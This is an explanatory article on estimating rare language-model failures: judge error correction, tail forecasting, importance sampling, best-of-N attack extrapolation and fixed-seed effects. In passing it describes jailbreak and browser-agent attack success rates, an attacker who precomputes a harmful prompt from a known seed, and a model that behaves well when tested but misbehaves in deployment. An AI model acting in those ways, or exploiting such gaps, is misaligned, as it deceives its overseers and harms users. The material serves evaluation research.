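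The prompts and settings used in testing should match those in deployment, because they can greatly change the failure rate. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the model failed to respond harmlessly to 5.33% of harmful requests when tested without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a product adds to every conversation. With the system prompt used on the company's chat website, the failure rate was 0.47%. This difference is larger than the change temperature caused in most of the experiments on harmful requests described earlier.

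A comparison of decoding methods should use the same system prompt, safety filters, length limit, judge and definition of failure for both designs. The definition should state whether gibberish counts as a failure. Each design should use the temperature and truncation it would have in deployment. The evaluator should also run the greedy design more than once, because real systems still vary between runs at temperature 0.

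#### Why lowering the temperature is not a way to reduce noise

Under the heading "Don't touch the thermostat!", Miller warns against using greedy decoding to get a more precise estimate, unless the evaluator wants to study the model at the new temperature. Repeated greedy runs give nearly the same score, but lowering the temperature changes p(x), so the test estimates the failure rate of a different system.

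In one of his examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right at temperature 1 is spread evenly between one third and 1 across the questions. On average, it gets a third of its answers wrong. Under greedy decoding, it gets only the questions where that chance is below one half wrong, and these make up a quarter of the total. The greedy test therefore gives a failure rate of 25% for a system that fails 33% of the time at temperature 1, and adding questions would not correct this.

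The greedy test may not be more precise. If the chance of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, the failure rate is 50% and the total variance of a single result is 1/4 with either method. With sampling, the random draws contribute 1/6 of variance and the differences between questions contribute 1/12, so collecting more answers per question makes the estimate more precise. With greedy decoding, the whole 1/4 comes from differences between questions.

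Wang points out that averaging many answers, by contrast, leaves the expected score unchanged. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) similarly distinguishes variation between prompts and repeated answers, which shrinks as an evaluator collects more of them, from the effects of fixed choices such as temperature and scoring method, which remain. The paper recommends reporting how the result changes under other choices.

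### When the judge makes mistakes

Most large tests use another language model as a judge to label each output. Suppose the judge catches every failure but wrongly flags 1% of safe outputs. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, the judge flags all 100 failures and 999 safe outputs out of 100,000. The measured rate is about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate, and about ten out of eleven flags are false.

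In general, write TPR for the share of failures that the judge flags (the true positive rate) and FPR for the share of safe outputs that it flags (the false positive rate). Then

measured rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng et al., 2025) shows that an imperfect judge pulls every score towards a fixed point. For example, a judge that misses 30% of wrong answers and flags 10% of right ones as wrong overstates failure rates below 25% and understates those above. Imperfect judges therefore usually overstate the rate of rare failures.

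False flags also make two designs harder to tell apart. With the judge that wrongly flags 1% of successes, true failure rates of 0.1% and 0.2% become measured rates of 1.10% and 1.20%. Detecting that difference takes about 182,000 trials per design, nearly eight times as many as with a perfect judge.

The chance of at least one false flag also grows with repeated draws. Tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety training, often count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of the model's answers. A judge with a false positive rate of 1% would flag at least one of 100 safe answers 63% of the time, if its errors were independent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that the success rates of several attack methods dropped markedly when it adjusted for the chance that a flagged answer was truly harmful. It recommends collecting several flagged answers per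 request instead of stopping at the first.

#### The correction

Rearranging the formula above gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the example, this is (1.099% − 1%)/0.99, or 0.1%. To estimate the judge's two error rates, people label a smaller set of outputs, called the calibration set, that the judge has also labelled. Lee and colleagues derive a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from this set as well as from the main test. They also show how to divide a limited number of human labels between failures and safe outputs to make the interval as narrow as possible. When failures are rare, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the FPR, so most of the labels should go to safe outputs.

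Even then, the correction is of little use for very rare failures. If people label 1,000 outputs as safe and the judge flagged ten of them, the estimated FPR is 1%, plus or minus about 0.6 points. The corrected failure rate of 0.1% has at least the same margin, so the true rate could be anywhere from zero to 0.7%. The corrected rate can also be negative, if the measured rate is below the estimated FPR.

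Reducing the margin to 0.05 points would take about 152,000 human labels of safe outputs. If people labelled outputs without the judge, about 15,400 labels would give the same precision. A better plan is to have the judge screen those 15,400 outputs and have people read the 170 or so it flags. This removes the false flags but not the failures the judge misses, so people would also need to check some of the outputs it passed.

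Sometimes a developer only needs to show that the failure rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this that limits the chance of approving an unsafe system. The test converts the permitted failure rate into the rate the judge would report, then subtracts a margin for chance and for uncertainty about the judge.

Suppose the limit on the failure rate is 1%, and the calibration set has 1,000 safe outputs, of which the judge flagged ten, and 50 failures, of which it flagged 48. At those error rates, the judge would flag 1.95% of outputs from a system that fails exactly 1% of the time. With 10,000 judged outputs and a 5% risk of wrong approval, the developer can approve the system only if the judge flags less than 1.39% of them, which corresponds to a corrected failure rate of about 0.4%. If the developer knew the judge's error rates exactly,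 the cutoff would be 1.72%. With unlimited judged outputs but the same calibration set, the cutoff would rise only to 1.44%. Feng and colleagues prove that using a judge makes the test more powerful than using human labels alone only if the judge is accurate enough.

#### A judge may treat two designs differently

Correcting for a judge's errors can do more harm than good in a comparison. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studies what happens when evaluators measure a judge's error rates on one model and use them to correct another model's scores. The correction divides by the judge's true positive rate minus its false positive rate (TPR − FPR), so a small difference magnifies any mismatch between the judge's error rates on the two models.

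Fiedler tested two judges on answers by two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On biology questions, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate for one judge, Mistral Large, was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Random guessing would give zero. In one of the case study's comparisons, using the same judge error rates for both models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was more accurate.

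The same could happen with two decoding methods for one model, since sampled text may be less coherent and harder to judge. Suppose the sampled design fails 0.1% of the time and the greedy design 0.2%. The judge catches every failure but wrongly flags 1.5% of safe sampled outputs and 1% of safe greedy ones. An evaluator who measures the judge's errors only on greedy outputs would get corrected failure rates of 0.6% for sampling and 0.2% for greedy decoding. Sampling would then appear to fail three times as often as greedy decoding, although it fails half as often.

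Fiedler recommends measuring and reporting TPR − FPR separately for each model, with confidence intervals. Another method, PPI++, starts from the human-labelled results for each model and uses the judge only to refine them. It performed better in his simulations when the judge was poor, but it needs human labels for every model compared.

Agreement between judges is not enough to show that either is accurate. Larsen had two judges label the same responses from two models, and the judges agreed 89.1% of the time. Yet for Llama 3.1 8B, the first judge gave more than one label to 32% of prompts and the second to 27.3%, a difference of almost five percentage points.

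### How developers report failure rates

Anthropic reports most of the safety rates in its September 2026 system card with a ± margin. Claude Fable 5.1's rate of harmless responses was 94.67% ± 0.73%, and the earlier Claude Opus 5's was 96.34% ± 0.16%. The 1.67-point gap is more than twice the combined margin of 0.75 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Margins of error are much wider for long conversations. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately in 60% ± 14% of conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 54% ± 14% for Claude Mythos 5. The six-point difference has a margin of error of about 20 points, so it is weak evidence of improvement.

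Some of the card's figures show that simple intervals work poorly near 0% and 100%. One child-safety result is 99.90% ± 0.15%, which extends above 100%, and results of exactly 0% or 100% have no margin of error. To apply the rule of three to those last results, readers would need the number of independent prompts.

The card describes a new test of political influence campaigns with 16 scenarios and ten conversations per scenario. If the true rate of appropriate responses were 85%, the standard error would be 2.8 percentage points if all 160 conversations were independent, but 8.9 points if every conversation within a scenario had the same result.

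Anthropic reported that attacks on browser agents succeeded 1.4% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 1.9% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5, each based on about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts. For 2,200 independent attempts, the Wilson interval around 1.4% runs from about 1.0% to 2.0%, so the two models may be equally vulnerable. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the attacker could make up to 100 attempts in the same environment.

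Reports also differ in what they count as one trial. The Decoder gives a 2.0% success rate for Opus 5 in a separate test by the security firm Gray Swan, but that is the rate after 15 attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the rate per attempt would be 0.13%.

The definition of failure can matter more than any of these margins. Anthropic describes its grading of harmful requests as deliberately conservative. Many of the responses it flagged for Fable 5.1 discouraged drug use but included details about how to make it safer. The 5.33% failure rate therefore includes answers that another evaluator might pass, and the ±0.73% margin does not account for such differences in grading.

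## How to estimate failures too rare to observe

A failure can be too rare to appear in a test and still happen every day in use. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a failure that occurs in one in a million messages would happen about 2,500 times a day.

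Measuring such a probability by plain sampling, which means drawing answers and counting the failures, takes a very large number of draws. A million draws would contain one failure on average, and 37% of the time they would contain none. For rare failures, the standard error is roughly the estimate divided by the square root of the number of failures seen. Getting the standard error down to 10% of the estimate therefore takes about 100 failures, or 100 million draws. Measuring p(x) that precisely for each of 1,000 prompts would take 100 billion draws.

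Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how much a small test can miss. They sent 313 harmful requests to five open chat models, once with greedy decoding and 10,000 times at temperature 1. The table gives the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer:

| Model | Greedy | 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
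| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of these answers may be judging errors, since the judge had 10,000 chances per request to flag a safe answer wrongly.

### Reading the probability directly

If the failure is one exact text, a tester can calculate p(x) without sampling by multiplying the probabilities of the text's tokens, as Hayes and colleagues did for memorised passages. For example, a 20-token text whose tokens each have a probability of 0.5 has a probability of 0.5^20, or about one in a million.

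The calculation must use the deployed system's temperature and truncation, because temperature strongly affects how often rare failures occur. In a choice between two tokens, a failure that occurs once in a million samples at temperature 1 occurs about once in a trillion at temperature 0.5 and once in a thousand at temperature 2.

But most failures, unlike memorised passages, can be worded in many ways. If a model could leak a door code in 1,000 equally likely sentences, the probability of each sentence is a thousandth of p(x). Nobody can list every insult or every piece of bad medical advice. Models that reason before answering are even harder to test this way, because the probability of an answer depends on the reasoning, so the tester would have to add up the results for every possible chain of reasoning.

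### Forecasting the worst inputs from a small test

A developer may be able to measure p(x) for 1,000 queries but expect to serve 100,000. The larger set will probably contain a query with a higher p(x) than any in the test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast how much higher. They call p(x) the elicitation probability, and their method has five steps:

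1. Estimate p(x) for every test query.
2. Convert each estimate into a score, −log(−log p(x)), using natural logarithms.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and for each one find the share of test queries that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line to these ten points: log(share) = a × score + b.
5. For a deployment of n queries, set the share to 1/n, solve for the score and convert it back into a probability, e^(−e^(−score)).

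A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, 1% has a score of −1.53, and 50% has a score of 0.37. Any score the line forecasts converts back into a probability between 0 and 1.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maximums, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. In one, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share falls in a straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues assume this pattern, partly by analogy with how language models' errors shrink during training, then check it against data.

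Suppose the line fitted to a test of 1,000 queries implies that one query in 100 has a p(x) of at least 0.01% and one in 1,000 has a p(x) of at least 0.1%. The scores for these two probabilities are −2.22 and −1.93, which makes a about −8.0 and b about −22.4. For 100,000 queries, the logarithm of the share is −11.5, so the score is (−11.5 + 22.4)/(−8.0), or −1.36. That converts to a p(x) of about 2%. The same line gives these forecasts:

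| Queries | Score | Highest p(x) expected |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | −1.65 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | −1.36 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | −1.07 | 5.4% |

The worst-query risk is the highest p(x) among n queries. The line also gives the behaviour frequency, the share of queries with a p(x) above a chosen threshold. In this example, about one query in 6.6 million has a p(x) above 10%.

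Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when each of the n queries gets one answer:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p(x_1)) × (1 − p(x_2)) × … × (1 − p(x_n))

To estimate the chance of at least one failure, Jones and colleagues simulate a deployment. They take the failure probabilities of ordinary queries from the test and the highest probabilities from the line. In the example, the top 1% of queries alone would produce about 0.5 failures on average in a deployment of 100,000 queries. The chance of at least one failure is therefore about 40% or more, even though the worst query probably fails only about 2% of the time.

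#### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 generated queries for each. In most tests, p(x) was the probability of one exact sentence, or of a keyword given the words before it. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of the worst query among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time.

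Over a wider range of test and deployment sizes, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line.

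The researchers also ran a smaller test that counted any answer containing the keyword. They drew 100 to 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries, and their worst-query forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. But 100 draws will usually miss a failure with a p(x) far below 1%, so the test provides little evidence about rarer failures.

Another experiment shows that the method can forecast failures under greedy decoding. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere, with a different system prompt each time. Greedy decoding picks the undesired option whenever its probability is above 0.5, so the greedy failure rate is the share of system prompts that push the probability above 0.5. When no system prompt in the test set did so, the forecasts missed the true rate by about one order of magnitude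 on average, compared with about four for the bell-curve method.

The line depends on only ten points, so a few unusual queries can change it. It can also miss a separate, rare kind of query that fails for a different reason. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) gives the probability that such a kind, making up a share ε of all queries, is absent from a test of m queries but present in a deployment of N:

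(1 − ε)^m × [1 − (1 − ε)^N]

If a rare kind of query makes up one in 100,000, there is a 99% chance that a test of 1,000 queries will include none of that kind and a deployment of a million will include at least one. The test's ten highest scores would then all come from ordinary queries, and the line through them would give no sign of the rare kind.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws answers from a second model, called the proposal, that fails more often than the model under test, so that there are enough failures to count. To correct for the higher failure rate, the tester weights each failing answer by its probability under the tested model divided by its probability under the proposal. The estimate of p(x) is the sum of these weights divided by the number of draws.

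Suppose a failing answer has a probability of one in a million under the tested model and one in ten under the proposal. In 1,000 draws from the proposal, it appears about 100 times and counts as 0.00001 each time. The sum is 0.001, and dividing by 1,000 gives one in a million. The standard error is about 10% of the estimate. Plain sampling would need about 100 million draws to be as precise.

The proposal must be able to produce every failure that the tested model can. Suppose the failure has two wordings, and the tested model produces each with a probability of 0.5 in a million. The proposal produces the first wording often but the second only once in a million draws. A test of 1,000 draws will almost certainly miss the second wording, so the estimate will be half the true probability, and nothing in the results will show the error.

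Angell and colleagues build the proposal by shifting the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. They then mix the altered model's token probabilities with the original's, which keeps the proposal similar to the original model and gives every possible answer a nonzero probability. Their method matched the estimates from 10,000 plain draws while using 10 to 20 times fewer draws. With 500 draws, it could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, whereas plain sampling would find no failure 95% of the time.

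Some of the researchers' estimates are as low as five in a trillion, which is too low to check with 10,000 plain draws. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and the researchers tested it only on single answers from models that do not reason before answering.

Liu and colleagues' method, weighted ensemble sampling, doesn't need a second model. It starts many answers at once and pauses them at intervals. At each pause, it groups the partial answers by how likely they seem to lead to a failure, then copies some and drops others so that the groups are about the same size. The partial answers left in each group share that group's original weight.

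For example, suppose that 98 of 100 partial answers look safe and two look risky. The method generates 50 continuations from each group. Those from the safe group have a total weight of 0.98, and those from the risky group have a total weight of 0.02, or 0.0004 each. If five continuations from the risky group end in failure and none from the safe group do, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average however the tester forms the groups, though poor grouping makes it less precise.

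*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses another method, moving step by step through possible answers and favouring those with the rare property. Its experiments measured the readability of children's stories rather than harmful behaviour.

### Rare failures of a deterministic system

A system that always takes the most probable token can also fail rarely. Its p(x) is 0 or 1 for every input, but it might be 1 for only one input in a million. The tester then has to search for rare inputs instead of rare draws.

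Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied this problem with three very small models that used greedy decoding. They generated inputs by drawing each token independently, for example from the tokens common in Spanish text or in computer code. They aimed to estimate how often a model's next token would be a particular target token. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true frequencies, then chose targets that appeared between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion.

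Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times. With that budget, plain sampling would produce, on average, less than one success, even for the most common targets. Wu and Hilton tried two kinds of alternative.

Importance sampling draws inputs that make the target token more likely and then reweights the results. One version adjusts the probability of each input token separately. The other changes one token at a time in a random walk, so it can find tokens that matter only in combination.

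Activation extrapolation records the model's activations on ordinary inputs, fits a simple statistical description to them and calculates how often activations that fit this description would produce the target. It does not need to find any input that produces the target. The better of its two versions, quadratic logit decomposition, splits each set of activations into two parts, assumes the parts are independent and combines every first part with every second part.

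Suppose the target appears only when both parts are high, and each part is high on one input in 1,000. Among 10,000 inputs, about ten have a high first part and ten have a high second part, but probably no input has both. Pairing every first part with every second part gives 100 million pairs, and both parts are high in about 10 × 10 = 100 of them. This gives an estimate of one in a million from 10,000 runs of the model. If the two parts tend to be high together, the estimate will be too low.

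The table gives each method's average penalty for errors, where lower is better. The first row gives the same best-fitting estimate to every target, which is about as well as plain sampling could do:

| Method | 1-layer model | 2-layer model | 4-layer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant estimate | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve fitted to logits | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
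| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best at every size. Wu and Hilton still see promise in activation extrapolation, because importance sampling is useless if the search finds no failing input. They give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into a 256-bit number. Finding an input that produces a chosen number is practically impossible, but treating the output as random gives that number a probability of one in 2^256.

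#### The 2026 follow-up

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) identifies a problem with that comparison. For the rarest targets, importance sampling often found nothing and returned an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton used a penalty that is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true frequencies, which a developer who needs an estimate would not have.

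Parulekar and Liu introduced a penalty that stays finite at zero and lets the user set how much more heavily to penalize underestimates than overestimates. Wu and Hilton's penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high.

They also introduced an estimator that breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps. If one set of activations in ten gets part of the way to producing the target, one in ten of those gets further, and so on for six steps, the probability is one in a million. Measuring each one-in-ten step takes far fewer samples than sampling directly until a one-in-a-million event occurs. The method draws activations from a fitted distribution, so its estimate can be wrong if the real activations follow a different one.

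When underestimates and overestimates were penalized about equally, the new estimator beat all the earlier methods on the 1-layer and 4-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the 2-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, quadratic logit decomposition did better than the new estimator because quadratic logit decomposition tends to overestimate. That bias might suit a developer checking for a catastrophic failure, but not one who has to investigate every alarm.

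For the rarest targets, even the "true" frequencies are uncertain. A target with a frequency of one in a billion would appear about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so its measured frequency would have a standard error of 48%. Both studies used tiny models, single-token outputs and inputs unlike real prompts, so it is unclear which method would work best on a commercial chatbot.

### From a hundred attempts to a thousand

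*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the share of harmful requests on which a model would fail at least once in N attempts. It extrapolates from a few attempts per input to many, whereas the method of Jones and colleagues extrapolates from a few inputs to many. (*Noisy but Valid* is by a different team, also led by a Feng.)

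They assume that p(x) varies between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The tester makes n attempts at each request, counts the failures and finds the α and β that make those counts most likely. This fit allows for the fact that a request with no failures in n attempts may still have a p(x) above zero. For large N,

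share of requests that fail at least once ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

This is the power law that Schaeffer and colleagues derived from uneven success rates, with α describing how many requests have a p(x) near zero and Γ again standing for the gamma function. The version that usually worked best starts from the share S that failed at least once in the n attempts actually made:

share after N attempts ≈ 1 − (1 − S) × (n/N)^α

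If 60% of requests fail at least once in 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the forecast is that 84% will fail at least once in 1,000 attempts (1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.4) and 94% in 10,000.

Feng, Liu and colleagues tested this on 159 harmful requests, using 12 combinations of prompting method, model and judge. From 100 attempts per request, they forecast the share of requests that would produce at least one failure within 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. Treating each request's observed failure rate as its true p(x) gave an average error of 12.04 points. This simpler method underestimates the share because it assigns a failure probability of zero to any request with no failures in 100 attempts. In one test of GPT-4.1-mini, the true share was 92.6%, the simple forecast was 77.2% and the beta forecast was 89.4%.

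The forecast depends on the assumed shape of the distribution near zero, where the test provides almost no information. A request with a p(x) of one in a million and a request that can never fail will both almost certainly produce no failures in 100 attempts. In the example, if the 40% of requests without a failure could never fail, perhaps because truncation removes the necessary tokens, the share with a failure would stay at 60% regardless of the number of attempts. The formula would still forecast 94% for 10,000 attempts and approach 100% with more attempts. The good results at 1,000 attempts show that the beta shape fits well for one tenfold extrapolation, but a forecast for a million attempts would depend much more on that shape.

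### When deployment inputs differ from test inputs

All of these methods can misestimate a deployed system's failure rate if its users send different inputs from those in the test, because the rate depends on the mix of inputs. The error can be very large for rare failures. If one difficult kind of query causes all the failures, and its share grows from one query in 10,000 in the test to one in 100 in deployment, the failure rate rises by a factor of 100.

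Even rewording a prompt without trying to make it more effective can change p(x) this much. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests in this way, 25 times each. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated p(x) was 0.14 in a million for the original and 1,400 in a million for the worst rewording. A precise estimate of p(x) for one prompt may therefore be a poor guide to p(x) for a near-identical one.

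The researchers then used 30% of the reworded requests to forecast the highest p(x) among the other 70%, and the forecasts were accurate. But the split was random, so most original requests probably had versions in both groups. The test therefore shows that the method works on new wordings of familiar requests, but not whether it works on new kinds of request.

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and leave changes in that distribution to later work. They suggest building tests from past usage or a small trial release, then updating the forecast as new queries arrive. This would catch gradual changes, but they note that people trying to misuse a model may adapt their queries to that model. The α and β of a beta forecast likewise apply only to the requests and prompting method used in the test.

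If a developer knows how the mix of queries will change, they can measure the failure rate for each kind of query and average those rates using the new proportions. This does not work for kinds of queries that were missing from the test.

Wu and Hilton discuss an extreme case, a model that recognises when it is being tested and misbehaves only in deployment. They suggest estimating its failure rate over a set of inputs so broad that every possible deployment input has some chance of appearing. Any particular dangerous input would then be extremely rare, so importance sampling might miss it and return an estimate of zero.

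## What fixed seeds and deterministic inference change

Two copies of a system that start their pseudo-random generators from the same seed get the same numbers, whereas forecasts of failure counts usually assume independent draws. Sharing a randomly chosen seed leaves the expected failure rate unchanged, but failures tend to happen all at once instead of one at a time.

### Copies that share a seed

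Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of a system, and each copy faces the same decision with a failure probability of 0.01. If every copy has its own seed, about 100 copies fail. If they all share one seed, they all act alike, so there is a 99% chance that no copy fails and a 1% chance that all 10,000 do. The expected number of failures is 100 in both cases.

| Seeds | Expected failures | Standard deviation | Chance of no failures |
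|---|---|---|---|
| A separate seed for each copy | 100 | 9.9 | almost 0 |
| 100 seeds, with 100 copies on each | 100 | 99 | 37% |
| One seed for all copies | 100 | 995 | 99% |

In general, if r is the correlation between the results of any two of n copies,

variance of the number of failures = n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The correlation r is 0 with separate seeds and 1 with one shared seed. Even a weak correlation matters when there are many copies. In this example, raising r from 0 to 0.01 increases the standard deviation from about 10 to about 100.

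The expected rate applies before anyone knows which seed the company will use. Once the company chooses a seed, the failure rate for this decision is either 0 or 100%, as it is under greedy decoding. The company could find out which by running a single copy in advance, but only if it knew exactly what input the copies would receive.

Shared seeds also make backup copies useless. If one copy fails 1% of the time, a majority vote among three copies with separate seeds fails about 0.03% of the time. Three copies with the same seed and input always agree, so their vote still fails 1% of the time.

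### Different inputs and repeated attempts

Copies that share a seed but receive different inputs may fail together. In the procedure Beckers describes, the system picks the token whose range contains the generator's number. Suppose 10,000 inputs each have a failure probability of 0.01, and the system uses the same number for all of them. If the failure always occupies the range from 0.99 to 1, either all the inputs fail or none do.

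Now suppose the inputs form 100 equal groups, and the failure occupies a different hundredth of the line in each group. Exactly one group fails whatever the number is, so there are always 100 failures, and the shared seed removes all variation in the count.

Long outputs are harder to predict because the system uses a new random number for every token. Once two texts have diverged, it uses the same number to choose from unrelated sets of options. Failures on unrelated prompts are therefore probably weakly correlated. But prompts that differ in a single name may produce nearly the same text and the same mistake.

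Retrying an identical prompt with the same seed does not help, because it produces the same answer. If an answer fails 30% of the time, five independent attempts all fail only 0.24% of the time, but five attempts with the same seed all fail 30% of the time. Similarly, a tester who sends one prompt 300 times with one seed has run only one trial, so the rule of three does not apply.

Developers can avoid this by giving each attempt its own seed and recording that seed. The draws are then independent for practical purposes, and developers can still, in principle, repeat any of them exactly.

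### Choosing the seed

An improbable action stays improbable only if nobody chooses the random seed based on its result. Suppose a system tries K seeds and keeps the output with the best score. If a harmful action always scores highest, the system takes it whenever it appears in any of the K draws, so selection can multiply the action's probability by up to K. An action with a probability of one in 10,000 per draw reaches about 1% with 100 seeds and 63% with 10,000.

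Developers select among draws in practice. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), which argues for randomness in language models, describes systems that draw 8 to 32 answers and return the one with the best internal score. Selection makes failures rarer if failed answers score lower, as when a programmer keeps a draft that passes automated tests.

Choosing the seed with the best score can also make a system look better than it is. Suppose a system has a 60% chance of solving each of 500 test tasks. A developer who tries 100 seeds and keeps the best will see a success rate of about 65.5% on average, but the system will still solve only about 60% of new tasks. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), a study of how researchers test game-playing agents, warns of a similar bias when researchers report the best score from a training run. It recommends a second,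 independent evaluation.

An opponent who knows the seed can calculate every draw in advance, so randomness no longer protects against them. For example, an attacker who has a copy of the model and knows the seed can try prompts privately until one produces a harmful answer. If the target system reproduces the calculation exactly, that prompt will work there on the first attempt. If the attacker didn't know the seed, the same prompt might work only 5% of the time.

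### Memorised moves in Atari games

A deterministic environment can hide how fragile an agent is. The Arcade Learning Environment is software for testing agents on Atari 2600 games. In its original version, every game started in the same state, and the same sequence of actions always had the same result. An agent could therefore get a high score by memorising a good sequence, without learning to respond to what was on the screen.

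*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* demonstrated this with an algorithm called the Brute, which stores the action sequences it has tried and replays the best one, occasionally taking a random action to look for improvements. In an earlier study with a different scoring procedure, the Brute outperformed the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

They then added randomness with "sticky actions". At each step there is a 25% chance that the game ignores the agent's new action and repeats the previous one. If a memorised sequence changes action 20 times, the chance that every change happens on time is 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. The researchers trained the Brute both with and without sticky actions, and did the same with DQN, a neural network that chooses actions from the screen image. The average scores in four of the five games were:

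| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

In the deterministic versions of Asterix and Space Invaders, the Brute scored about twice as high as DQN. With sticky actions, it scored far below DQN in both games.

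Randomising only the start of a game is a weaker test. Some researchers made agents do nothing for a random number of steps before play began, but everything after that was deterministic. The study notes that an agent could still exploit bugs with a perfectly timed sequence of actions, as in the game Q*bert.

Robustness may reduce performance in deterministic settings. In an experiment by Hausknecht and Stone that the study reproduces, an agent trained with random disturbances scored lower than a memorising agent when the games were deterministic, but held up better when they were not. The study also reports that agents taking occasional random actions tend to outscore purely greedy agents in these games, which fits Keshari's results for Miner, Coinrun and Heist.

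Sticky actions soon became common. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for reinforcement-learning research, turned them on by default. *First return, then explore* (2020) tested its agent, Go-Explore, with both sticky actions and random starts. Both methods put the randomness in the environment, so they can expose a fragile agent even if it always takes its most probable action.

### Why temperature 0 often varies

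Greedy decoding makes no random draws, yet language models often give different answers to the same prompt at temperature 0. Atil and colleagues documented this in 2024 with five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3. They ran eight sets of multiple-choice questions ten times each, with the temperature at 0 and the seed fixed. On some sets, accuracy differed by up to 15 percentage points between the best and worst runs.

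GPT-4o answered 100 college maths questions in each of ten runs. Its median score per run was 69%, but it got 88% of the questions right at least once and only 44% right every time. It did not produce identical text across all ten runs for any question. Longer answers tended to vary more. When Atil and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on their own hardware, without the usual methods for speeding up a shared service, its output was deterministic.

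#### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds this to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

A language model adds up a huge number of products to calculate each logit. Models often use a 16-bit format called BF16, which keeps two or three significant digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 1.00012, which BF16 stores as exactly 1. The 32-bit format FP32 keeps about seven digits.

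They ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 hardware set-ups that differed in the type and number of graphics processors and in how many prompts the system processed at once. The standard deviation of accuracy across set-ups on AIME'24, a competition maths test, was:

| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.2 points | 5.7 points | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.6 points | 6.0 points | 0 |
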